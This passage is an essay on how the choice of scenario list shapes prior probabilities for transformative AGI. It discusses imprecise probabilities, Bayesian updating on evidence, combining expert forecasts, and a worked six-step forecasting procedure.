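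The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, published its own set of five scenarios in 2025. It looked for those most relevant to policymaking, drawing on real events and expert opinion. That is a sensible way to choose scenarios for policymakers, but it gives forecasters no reason to treat the five as equally likely. Such a list may include an unlikely arms race because the damage would be enormous, and omit a much more likely future because it would require no new policy.

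These scenario sets contain no forecasts, so they can't be used to show how lists affect probabilities. They may still influence forecasts that people make later. Tetlock's experts gave too much probability to futures they had just worked through in detail, and officials who spend a day on five AI scenarios may do the same. An organiser could test this by asking half the participants for their probability of transformative AGI by a fixed date before the exercise, and the other half afterwards.

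## Should the starting point be a range of probabilities?

A forecaster whose lists give 1/3, 1/2 and 3/4 for transformative AGI could start from the whole range instead of choosing one. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability. They represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and often picture the set as a committee in which each member holds one of the distributions. The person's probability for an event then ranges from the lowest probability any member gives it to the highest.

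The main argument for ranges, made by Davidson's reviewer, is that a single number can't show how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that our beliefs about a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses should differ from our beliefs about a coin we know nothing about. We can express that difference by giving heads a probability of exactly 1/2 for the first coin and a range of 0 to 1 for the second.

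Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference lies in how much new evidence changes each probability. By Laplace's rule, one more head raises the probability of heads from 50% to 50.5% for the first coin and to 67% for the second. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the first coin.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects ranges but gives an example in their favour. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. There are no useful statistics or symmetries for judging whether the next object will be toothpaste, so probabilities of 18%, 54% and 91% all seem unjustified. A list of AI futures is much more like this bag than like a coin.

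### Walley's marbles

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed a way to get ranges of probabilities from observations. He imagined drawing marbles from a bag without being able to list the possible colours beforehand. He required that our conclusions not depend on the list of outcomes we use to describe the draws.

Equal shares fail this test because the probability of red depends on how many colours we list. In Walley's example, as described in Bernard (2006), *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, the draws are blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. Laplace's rule, extended to several colours, adds one imaginary marble of each listed colour to the record. If we list only "red" and "not red", the probability that the next marble is red is 2/8, or 25%. If we list red, blue and green, it is 2/9, or 22%, and if we list ten colours, it is 2/16, or 12.5%.

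Walley's solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, fixes the total number of imaginary marbles, *s*, however many colours we list. It then considers every way of dividing them among the colours. If *n* of *N* real draws were red, the lowest probability of red comes from making no imaginary marble red, and the highest from making them all red:

*n*/(*N* + *s*) to (*n* + *s*)/(*N* + *s*)

Merging blue and green into "not red" changes none of these quantities, so the range stays the same. Walley suggested a value of *s* between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009).

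| Draws | Red | Range with *s* = 1 | Range with *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 5 | 0 | 0–17% | 0–29% |
| 6 | 1 | 14–29% | 12.5–37.5% |
| 60 | 10 | 16–18% | 16–19% |

The first row follows from two principles that *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) treats as essential to prior ignorance. The symmetry principle requires the same probability range for every outcome on a list we know nothing about. The embedding principle requires an event's range to stay the same when we describe it with a different list.

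Suppose that transformative AGI by 2043 is one of *n* cells. By symmetry, all the cells have the same lowest probability. It can't exceed 1/*n*, because the lowest probabilities of separate cells can't add up to more than 1. By embedding, it must also stay the same however large *n* is, so it must be zero. The same reasoning gives a lowest probability of zero for no transformative AGI by 2043, so the highest probability that it arrives by then is 1.

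Walley's model removes partition dependence, but it gives a forecaster who has only a list of scenarios a probability range of 0 to 1. She needs observations to narrow that range, and the arrival of transformative AGI is a one-time event that she can't observe repeatedly.

### A record of failures

She could treat the years of failed AI research as draws from the bag, as in Laplace's rule. By the end of 2020, research had gone 64 years without producing AGI as Davidson defines it. With *s* at 1, the probability of AGI in the following year therefore ranges from 0 to 1/65. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, it ranges from 0 to 20%, and the upper end is the same as the figure from the time-invariant rule. With *s* at 2, the upper end for those 16 years rises to 36%.

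The lower end of the range stays at zero until somebody succeeds. The upper end still depends on when the search began, because Walley's requirement covers how we group outcomes but not what we count as an observation.

She might try to raise the lower end by using Davidson's range for the first-trial probability, 1/1,000 to 1/100. But with *s* at 2, a first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to 1/3,300 after 64 failures, even though a true probability of 1/100 would produce 64 straight failures 53% of the time. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) found the same fault in an engineering problem where some kinds of failure had never occurred, and concluded that the model with *s* at 2 learns too fast from zero counts. If *s* is 100 instead, the 1/100 falls only to 1/164. A forecaster who uses outside knowledge about the first trial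 therefore also needs outside knowledge about *s*.

### Ranges that never narrow

Walley's range narrows with evidence, but other ranges that start at 0 to 1 do not. Suppose the food inspector's committee starts with every probability from 0 to 1 that the kitchen is careless. An infected dish multiplies each member's odds by 20, but for any probability she names, some member started low enough to end up there. Her range therefore stays at 0 to 1, even after a thousand infected dishes. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

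According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susanna Rinard takes inertia as proof that 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Leaving out the most extreme probabilities solves this problem. Even a range of 1–99% becomes 17–99.95% after one infected dish.

For repeated events such as coin tosses, Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, shows that stubborn committee members, rather than extreme starting points, keep the range from narrowing. A member who starts at 90% for heads with the weight of a million imaginary tosses will still be at 89.99% after a hundred tails. Without a limit on stubbornness, the committee always includes someone who has hardly moved. Walley's *s* sets such a limit, so his range can start at 0 to 1 and still narrow.

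Bradley regards the limit as a matter of how cautious a person wants to be. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* objects to such solutions because people adopt ranges so that their beliefs reflect only their evidence, but no evidence shows which slow-to-update members to remove. The objection seems logically right to me but not very damaging in practice.

Excluding probabilities below 1% or above 99% is a judgement, but a much milder one than choosing a single number.

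### Ranges that widen

Evidence can also make a range wider. Roger White devised a puzzle about a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about, such as that transformative AGI will arrive by 2043. An oracle who knows whether the claim is true writes the claim on one side of the coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on heads. The oracle then paints over the markings that show which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim facing up.

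Before the toss, your probability of heads was exactly 1/2. Now that the claim has landed face up, the coin shows heads if and only if the claim is true, so your probability of heads must match your probability of the claim. If that was the range from 0 to 1, your probability of heads widens from 1/2 to the same range, and it would have widened in the same way if the denial had landed face up. White finds this absurd, since you seem to learn nothing about heads from the toss. According to *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008), he used the game to defend the old-fashioned answer that a claim you have no clue about has a probability of 1/2.

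Supporters of ranges reply that you learn something from the toss unless the claim's probability is exactly 1/2. Someone who gave the claim 90% should give heads 90% after seeing the claim face up, and someone who gave it 10% should give heads 10%. The committee's members already disagreed about the claim, and after the toss that disagreement leads them to disagree about heads too.

Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account still leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the principle that your present beliefs should match the ones you expect to hold later. If so, supporters of ranges must give up that principle or accept a precise probability in White's case. But White's own answer is no easier to accept, because it brings back the contradiction of Keynes's unseen book.

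### What should someone with a range do?

Elga objects that ranges give no acceptable guidance for decisions. Suppose your probability of transformative AGI by 2043 is 10–80%, you care only about money, and someone offers you two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if AGI arrives by then and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if AGI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Declining either bet on its own seems reasonable, but taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so declining both is a mistake whatever you think about AI. Someone with a single probability never declines both, because at least one of them always has a positive expected value for her.

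Elga considers several rules that would prevent the mistake. You could bet according to the middle of your range, 45%, but then you might as well have a precise probability. You could narrow your range whenever you act, but declining Bet A would then make you more confident that AGI is coming, even though you've learned nothing about it. Or you could plan to accept Bet B after declining Bet A. Elga replies that Bet B offers the same money whether or not anyone offered you Bet A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

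Elga later accepted, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that his argument doesn't work against one rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected value. Once you hold Bet A, adding Bet B turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5, so you would take it. You can foresee this, so you accept both. Strangely, though, people who follow this rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

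Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply instead that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which number a forecaster should use, because he requires a rational person to have a precise probability but allows that the same evidence may permit several.

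### DiGiovanni on best guesses

In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued against always acting on a best guess. When the evidence leaves many probabilities equally defensible, he thinks, choosing one of them is arbitrary, and so is taking an action that looks best only because of that choice. His answer to the problem of the two bets is that people can commit in advance to avoiding the losing combination.

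A supporter of this reply compared it to a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if he believes the hitchhiker will pay him once they reach town. The hitchhiker will then have no selfish reason to pay, but he does better if he is someone who keeps such a commitment. The supporter argued that if keeping it is rational for people with precise probabilities, it should be rational for people with ranges too.

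A critic repeated Elga's point that an earlier commitment can't matter to someone who cares only about money. The critic also objected that ranges are supposed to leave her free to decline Bet A. The supporter answered that ranges needn't do so in every situation. The commitment reply prevents the sure loss of $5, but only by letting past choices affect what is rational now. People who reject that in the hitchhiker case will reject it here too.

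A range of probabilities is enough to settle many practical decisions. Suppose a precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of AGI by 2043 exceeds 5%. If the range is 10–80%, the precaution is worth taking at every probability in it. The range leaves the decision open only when the break-even probability falls inside it.

### Broad timelines are not ranges of probability

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in March 2026 that people should have broad timelines for AI rather than short or long ones. A person with a broad timeline spreads probability over many years but still gives each date a single probability, so this is not an argument for imprecise probability. Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038, and its middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away. His threshold is AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological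 progress.

He gives two main reasons. First, well-informed people disagree about the date, and a narrow forecast implies that most of them are badly wrong. Second, many of those people have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI soon, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his middle 80% runs from 2027 to after 2050.

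Ord uses his precise probabilities to make plans. He thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so he values a book at 80% of what it would otherwise be worth. That makes it better than a quick project worth 70% of that original amount. Someone who put the chance of arrival within five years at 10–50% would value the book at 50–90%, and couldn't say which project was better.

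Most critics accepted the broad range but disputed what follows from it. One thought most people should still focus on early arrival, because their work would make more difference if AI came soon. Another objected that Ord's examples of transformative change, such as AI that could take over or that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, might happen at very different times and would be hard to verify. Ord agreed the examples were vague, but said a precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, would leave forecasters estimating the difficulty of the last 1% instead of the date that matters for planning.

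Ord also suggests that averaging three forecasters' distributions would be a fairly good starting point. That brings back the problem of equal shares. If three forecasters put the chance of transformative AGI by some date at 60%, 30% and 10%, the average is 33%. Adding a fourth who agrees with the first raises it to 40%, even if both rely on the same argument.

### Reporting several lists side by side

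A forecaster can publish the priors from several reasonable lists, which gives some of the benefit of a range without settling these disputes. These are the results for the three running scenarios, without a catch-all or a date, when both "Solving Intelligence" and "Comprehensive AI Systems" count as transformative.

| How she divides the futures | Prior for transformative AGI |
|---|---|
| Asks first whether governments ban the technology | 33% |
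| Splits "No takeoff" into three causes | 40% |
| Asks first whether there is a takeoff | 50% |
| Gives the three scenarios equal shares | 67% |
| Asks first whether today's methods are enough | 75% |

Readers can then see which conclusions depend on the list. A precaution that saves $100 if transformative AGI arrives is worth buying at $30 on all five lists, but at $45 on only three. The table also makes it harder for a forecaster to pick whichever list gives the answer she wanted, and it shows which choices matter most, such as which question to ask first.

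The spread from 33% to 75% is not a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. These five lists are not a random sample, so nobody can say how often a spread like this would contain the right answer. Another list can only widen the spread or leave it unchanged, whereas more data usually narrows a confidence interval.

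There is no special reason to start from the middle of the range either. The five priors average 53%, but that average weights each list equally, so adding a near-copy of one list would change it. The lists can also share a mistake. All five leave out futures that nobody thought of, so the fact that they all give a prior of at least 33% is no evidence that the prior should be that high.

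## How should detailed analysis change the starting probability?

The forecaster's prior for transformative AGI ranged from 33% to 75%, depending on how she divided the three running scenarios. She may hope that the choice of list will stop mattering once she studies the evidence, and she can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much evidence that would take.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

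posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose two forecasters use different lists, and their priors for transformative AGI by a certain date are 1/5 and 4/5, or odds of 1:4 and 4:1. They study the same evidence and agree that it is ten times as probable if transformative AGI arrives by that date as if it doesn't. Multiplying their odds by ten gives 10:4 and 40:1, or probabilities of about 71% and 98%. The gap between them has shrunk from 60 percentage points to about 26.

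| Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a prior of 1/5 | Posterior from a prior of 4/5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| 3 | 43% | 92% | 49 points |
| 10 | 71% | 98% | 26 points |
| 30 | 88% | 99% | 11 points |
| 71 | 95% | 99.6% | 5 points |

Updating priors of 20% and 80% on evidence with a likelihood ratio of *L* gives posteriors that differ by 15*L*/((*L* + 4)(4*L* + 1)). This difference falls to five percentage points when *L* is about 71, or about 1/71 if the evidence is against transformative AGI.

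The food inspector would pass the likelihood ratio of 71 with her second infected dish, because two dishes give a ratio of 400. An AI forecaster has no test that strong. If each of her findings is twice as probable with transformative AGI as without it, she needs slightly more than six independent findings to reach 71. For the less extreme priors of 1/3 and 3/4, a ratio of 31 brings the answers within five percentage points of each other if the evidence favours arrival. If the evidence counts against arrival, the ratio must be about 1/46.

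Even then, the disagreement is only less visible, because the two forecasters' odds started out 16 times apart and multiplying both by the same number leaves them 16 times apart. At a ratio of 71, one forecaster gives a 5.3% chance that transformative AGI won't arrive in time and the other gives 0.35%. That difference would matter a great deal to someone insuring against its late arrival.

The same evidence can widen the gap between people who start with different priors. Priors of 1% and 10% differ by nine percentage points, but a likelihood ratio of 10 raises them to about 9% and 53%. So the choice of list matters unless the evidence is strong enough to bring both probabilities close to 0 or both close to 1, or every list leads to the same decision.

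In practice, forecasters still disagree after updating on new evidence. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for the Automated Coder to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had seen the same data and moved their dates by about the same amount, but ended up two years apart.

### Splitting a scenario and adding a new one

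A forecaster who splits a scenario into more specific ones after setting her prior should divide that scenario's probability among them, instead of assigning equal probabilities to everything on the new list. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build this requirement into their model of how beliefs change when people become aware of new possibilities. They contrast it with Ahn and Ergin's theory, in which the probabilities of the parts can add up to more or less than the probability of the whole.

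The probability of a finding under a broad scenario should equal the average of its probabilities under each cause of that scenario, weighted by how probable each cause is. Suppose a forecaster splits "No takeoff" into three equally probable causes: a ban, technical failure and a catastrophe. If a finding has a probability of 60% under a ban and 15% under each of the other two, its probability under "No takeoff" is 30%. Using that figure, the short list and the long one give the same posterior for transformative AGI, provided the priors for the three causes add up to the prior for "No takeoff". If she instead uses 15% for "No takeoff" because she considered only technical failure, the two lists give different posteriors.

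A genuinely new scenario is harder to handle, because its probability has to be taken from the existing ones. In one of Karni and Vierø's examples, Columbus could have listed drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not discovering a continent he had never heard of. Their rule reduces the probability of each old possibility by the same fraction, which keeps the ratios between them unchanged. Say a forecaster gives "Solving Intelligence" 25%, "Comprehensive AI Systems" 25% and "No takeoff" 50%, and then thinks of a future in which people merge with machines. If she gives it 10%, the others fall to 22.5%, 22.5% and 45%. Transformative AGI rises from 50% to 55% if the new scenario counts as transformative, and falls to 45% if it doesn't. She has to choose the 10% herself, because the rule fixes only the ratios between the old scenarios.

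If her list has a catch-all, she can take the new scenario's probability from it. Suppose her three named scenarios have probabilities of 20%, 20% and 40%, the catch-all has 20%, and she assumes that half of the catch-all is transformative, for a total transformative probability of 50%. Moving 5 points from the catch-all to a new transformative scenario raises that total to 52.5% and leaves the three named scenarios unchanged. This also preserves the ratios among them, so the two methods differ only in where the new scenario's probability comes from.

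Wenmackers and Romeijn are stricter about the catch-all. They leave its prior as an unknown, τ, and multiply the probability of every listed hypothesis by 1 − τ. This factor cancels when we compare two listed hypotheses, but it stays in the probability of each one. A forecaster who follows them can say that "No takeoff" is twice as probable as "Solving Intelligence", but she can give a probability for transformative AGI only by assuming that one of her listed scenarios is right.

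The ratio rule is a good default, but it has exceptions. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson imagine that you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that the two are planning your surprise party, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to their simply being warm friends, so the ratio between two old possibilities has rationally changed. Refining the existing possibilities can also change their ratio. In another example from the paper, someone wondering whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy in a foreign language realises that the difficulty of the language matters too. She thinks the owner would choose easy language and associates easy language with thrillers, so she now considers a thriller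 more likely.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratios should stay fixed only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. In AI forecasting, it will often be relevant. A person who first thinks of AI systems doing most AI research might reasonably move probability from "Comprehensive AI Systems", with its century of gradual tuning, to "Solving Intelligence". But she should be able to explain why, because otherwise she can reach any answer she likes by inventing scenarios.

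### Using each piece of evidence once

The food inspector thought of contaminated test strips only because all five dishes had tested positive. She can still use those results to judge the idea, as long as her prior is the probability she would have given it before she ordered anything. If that prior is 1%, with the rest split evenly between the two kinds of kitchen, the results raise the probability of contaminated strips to 98.4%. But if she raises her prior to 50% because of the results and then applies the same results again, she gets 99.98%, which makes her chance of being wrong look about a hundred times smaller than it is.

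Even without this mistake, hypotheses invented to fit old data are risky. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses ordinary Bayesian updating's guarantee that enough data will lead to the true hypothesis. This is because people can keep inventing false hypotheses that fit all the data so far. The paper's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence, so the inspector would have to test more dishes, ideally with a fresh box of strips. That seems too strict for a one-off forecast, where there may be no new evidence to collect. But it is a sensible warning against building an AI scenario around last year's graph and then citing the graph as evidence for it.

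The source of a prior also determines which evidence is left to update on. Davidson's estimates already account for the failure to build AGI by 2020, and the ten-step forecast already includes its research on chips and running costs. A prior taken from an expert survey in spring 2026 presumably reflects most of what the public knew about AI by then. It may also need correcting for respondents' tendency to spread probability evenly across the listed scenarios before it is updated on new evidence.

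When several findings have a common cause, the forecaster has to judge each finding's probability given the ones she has already used, as with the ten steps. Suppose her prior is 1/5 and she has six findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. If they are independent under each hypothesis, the combined ratio is 64 and her posterior is 94%. If all six are consequences of one fact, such as a single impressive new model, the combined ratio is still 2 and her posterior is 33%.

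The AI Futures Project's four reasons for forecasting earlier dates show how easily findings overlap. One is a new version of METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete, another is three new models' results on those tests, and a third is a faster estimated trend based on both. The fourth is that Kokotajlo lowered the score he thinks an Automated Coder needs, because one of the three new models, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The forecasters reasonably entered these changes into a single forecasting model. A reader who treated them as four separate updates would count much of the same evidence several times.

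The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the results of a small forecasting survey that METR had published earlier, so someone who sees the figures in both places has still seen only one survey.

### Combining experts who use different lists

Experts rarely divide the future the same way. One may divide it by which laboratory succeeds, another by how much electricity will be available. Bordley (2009), in *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*, argues that forcing experts to use one partition could make their judgements less informative. In his method, each expert assigns probabilities over a partition of her own choosing, and the person consulting them then updates their own beliefs about the event they care about.

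The client needs to know the experts' starting probabilities as well as their final ones. In a simplified example, which is not Bordley's own formula, one expert uses a five-cell list, starts at 2/5 for transformative AGI and ends at 1/2 after studying the evidence. The evidence raised her odds from 2:3 to 1:1, a factor of 1.5. Another expert uses a two-cell list, starts at 1/2 and ends at 2/3, so his odds rose by a factor of 2. If they studied independent evidence, a client with a prior of 1/3 should multiply her odds by 3, which gives 60%. If they read the same reports, the client should multiply her odds by something between 1.5 and 2, which gives 43–50%. Averaging the experts' final probabilities gives 58% in both cases, and that figure depends on their lists as well as their evidence.

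Dietrich, who studies how a group should combine its members' beliefs, argues that pooling private information efficiently requires the members' priors as well as their final opinions. AI forecasters seldom publish their priors, so readers usually have to guess how much of a published probability comes from evidence.

A forecaster working alone can average over her own lists, but the order of the steps matters if she keeps the weights fixed. Suppose she gives equal weight to a list with a prior of 1/5 and one with a prior of 4/5, which averages to 1/2. Evidence that has a probability of 50% with transformative AGI and 5% without it, a ratio of 10, raises this to 91%. If she instead updates each list separately and then averages with equal weights, she gets 84%. This repeats the mistake that Davidson illustrated with his button, because the evidence was more likely under the second list and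 the weights should reflect that. Changing them to about 25% for the first list and 75% for the second gives 91% again.

Averaging also starts a regress, because the forecaster needs weights for her lists, and equal weights are open to the same objection as equal shares. She could group similar lists into families and weight the families equally, but then she must decide what counts as a family. No further level of averaging will make the result neutral. In practice, she can stop once switching between reasonable weights no longer changes her decision.

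### A survey about evidence that doesn't exist yet

Likelihood ratios for AI are mostly guesswork, but we can calculate some from one survey. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how particular test results would change their predictions. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

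The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines larger computers with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration could lead to transformative AGI, but it is not the same thing.

The median expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. The organisers then asked for the same probability assuming that AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The median rose to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters.

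METR concludes that seeing such a result, or failing to see it, would resolve most of the disagreement on this question. When the medians are converted to odds, the superforecasters' odds rose by a factor of 2.5 and the experts' by a factor of 1.03. If the experts' odds had also risen by a factor of 2.5, their median would have reached 39%, and the gap between the groups would have grown from 12 percentage points to 21. So the groups converged because they disagreed about what the result would mean, and that disagreement happened to offset their disagreement about the starting probability.

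A consistent superforecaster whose probability would rise from 8% to 18% if AI matched researchers on month-long projects can't have given that result more than a 44% chance, since 18% of 44% is already 8%. If superforecasters and experts both gave it a 30% chance and it didn't happen, the superforecasters should drop to about 4% and the experts to just under 20%, leaving them 16 points apart, further than when they started.

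An expected result can't change the probability much either. Both groups thought that AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would be weak evidence, because many already expected it to happen by 2027. Someone who is 95% sure of a result and gives acceleration a 20% chance can raise that chance to at most 21% when the result comes in. A panel of experts agreeing that AI can replace human researchers would matter more. In that case, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, which takes a likelihood ratio of at least 4 when starting from 20%. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

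The groups stayed far apart on the consequences of acceleration. The organisers asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a doubling of world energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' probabilities by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' stayed very low. Part of the disagreement was about what the scenario contained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, whereas the superforecasters were split, so people were giving probabilities for different futures.

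Eighteen people are too few to settle this. With eight experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so one person's change of mind could produce the half-point rise. METR calls the results suggestive, says the experts do not represent the field, and warns that some medians are fragile because answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The ratios above also treat each group's median as one person's opinion, but they are still a rough guide to size. The superforecasters regarded AI outperforming researchers on month-long projects as quite striking news, and they gave it a ratio of 2.5, far below 71.

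### What do the findings from 2025 and 2026 support?

A forecaster can judge recent findings by asking how probable each one would be under different futures. For example, AI progress from 2026 to 2030 could plateau, averaging less than half its 2024–2025 speed; stay steady, averaging from half to double that speed; or accelerate rapidly, averaging more than double. Every possible speed falls into exactly one of these cases, so the list needs no catch-all.

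METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, often 50%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), horizons on research-like tasks have doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In April 2026, Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland put it at 4.5, down from their earlier median of 5.5. Some of that revision came from METR's new set of tests rather than a change in AI, but three newly tested models did continue the faster trend that began in 2024.

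Horizons kept growing at their new speed but didn't speed up again. This counts only moderately against a plateau, because one could still begin in 2027, and slightly against rapid acceleration. The lack of further acceleration is part of the same finding, so listing it separately would count the same graph twice.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, which is less sensitive to the quirks of METR's tasks. But the index scores many of the same models, so a forecaster who has already accounted for METR's trend should update only a little further if the index shows a similar one. A clear disagreement between the two would be much more informative.

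The AI Futures Project reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. That customers pay this much is good evidence that coding agents are useful outside tests. It is weaker evidence about future progress, because the revenue reflects the same growth in coding ability as METR's trend.

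*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the share of AI research done by AI as the most direct evidence on whether progress will accelerate, and describes automation as limited but increasing. It cautions that laboratories may need more automation just to maintain their current pace, so a rising share is compatible with steady progress. It also notes that most of the evidence comes from researchers at leading laboratories, who have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution.

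That incentive weakens the evidence. Suppose heavy automation has an 80% chance of existing now if rapid acceleration is coming and a 20% chance if a plateau is coming, so that its existence would favor acceleration by a ratio of 4 to 1. Suppose also that laboratories always report heavy automation when it exists and report it half the time when it doesn't. The chance of a report is then 90% if acceleration is coming and 60% if a plateau is coming, so the report favors acceleration by only 1.5 to 1. These numbers are invented, but any tendency to exaggerate lowers the ratio.

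Better data could restore some of the strength. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that developers report AI and human results on the same research tasks, and rates this as highly feasible. Laboratories' internal productivity records would be more informative, but they are private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on research automation mixed. It cites a benchmark on which AI agents beat people at two-hour tasks but had lower success rates at eight-hour ones. A forecaster should check which models were tested before using such a result, because with horizons doubling every four months, a year-old comparison is badly out of date.

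The next table assigns invented percentages to these findings for illustration. Each row assumes the forecaster already knows the findings in the rows above it.

| Finding | If progress plateaus | If progress is steady | If progress accelerates rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend continued at its post-2024 speed into early 2026 | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Coding agents earned billions of dollars | 50% | 60% | 60% |
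| Laboratories reported that AI does a growing share of research | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| All three | 10.5% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

Together the findings favour steady progress over a plateau by a factor of 2.7, and over rapid acceleration by a factor of 1.3. Someone else could defend quite different entries, but to reach a ratio of 71 they would have to claim that at least one of the findings would have been very surprising under one of the three futures. That is hard to believe of any of these findings.

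### From a first list to a final probability

The whole procedure fits into six steps. The example continues with the invented numbers from the table.

1. **Fix the event and the date.** The forecaster wants the probability of transformative AGI by the end of 2043.

2. **Write the first list and set a cut-off for evidence.** She gives a plateau, steady progress and rapid acceleration 1/3 each, and notes that this prior uses nothing from 2026. If she refines a cell later, its parts will share its 1/3.

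3. **Connect the list to the event.** None of the three cells settles whether transformative AGI arrives by 2043, so she estimates its probability in each. She chooses 10% after a plateau, 40% after steady progress and 80% after rapid acceleration. Her prior is the average, 43%.

4. **Judge the evidence.** She groups findings that share a cause, and estimates how probable each is in every cell, given the findings she has already used. She writes these numbers down before she calculates the answer, so that she can't adjust them to get a result she likes.

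5. **Update.** She multiplies each cell's prior by the probability of all three findings and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A plateau falls to 17%, steady progress rises to 47% and rapid acceleration to 35%. The probability of transformative AGI by 2043 is now 0.17 × 10% + 0.47 × 40% + 0.35 × 80%, or about 49%.

6. **Repeat with a second list.** A colleague might have distinguished between a plateau caused by technical limits and one caused by shortages or regulation, and given all four cells 1/4. This is a fresh start with a different list and not a refinement of the first, which would have left the answer at 49%. A plateau now begins with 1/2, so the prior for transformative AGI is 35%. If the findings are equally probable under both kinds of plateau, the posterior is 43%.

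The two lists' probabilities of transformative AGI began eight percentage points apart and ended six apart, so the evidence did little to settle the choice between them. The evidence multiplied the odds by 1.26 on the first list and by 1.42 on the second, because "no transformative AGI by 2043" covers several futures, which the lists weight differently. Forecasters who agree about every entry in the table can therefore still disagree about the likelihood ratio for transformative AGI.

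The forecaster should report both 43% and 49%, and then vary her other judgements in the same way. If she raises the chance of transformative AGI after steady progress from 40% to 60%, her answer on the first list rises from 49% to 58%. This changes her answer more than switching lists does, so she would do better to study what another few years of steady progress would lead to than to look for a third list.
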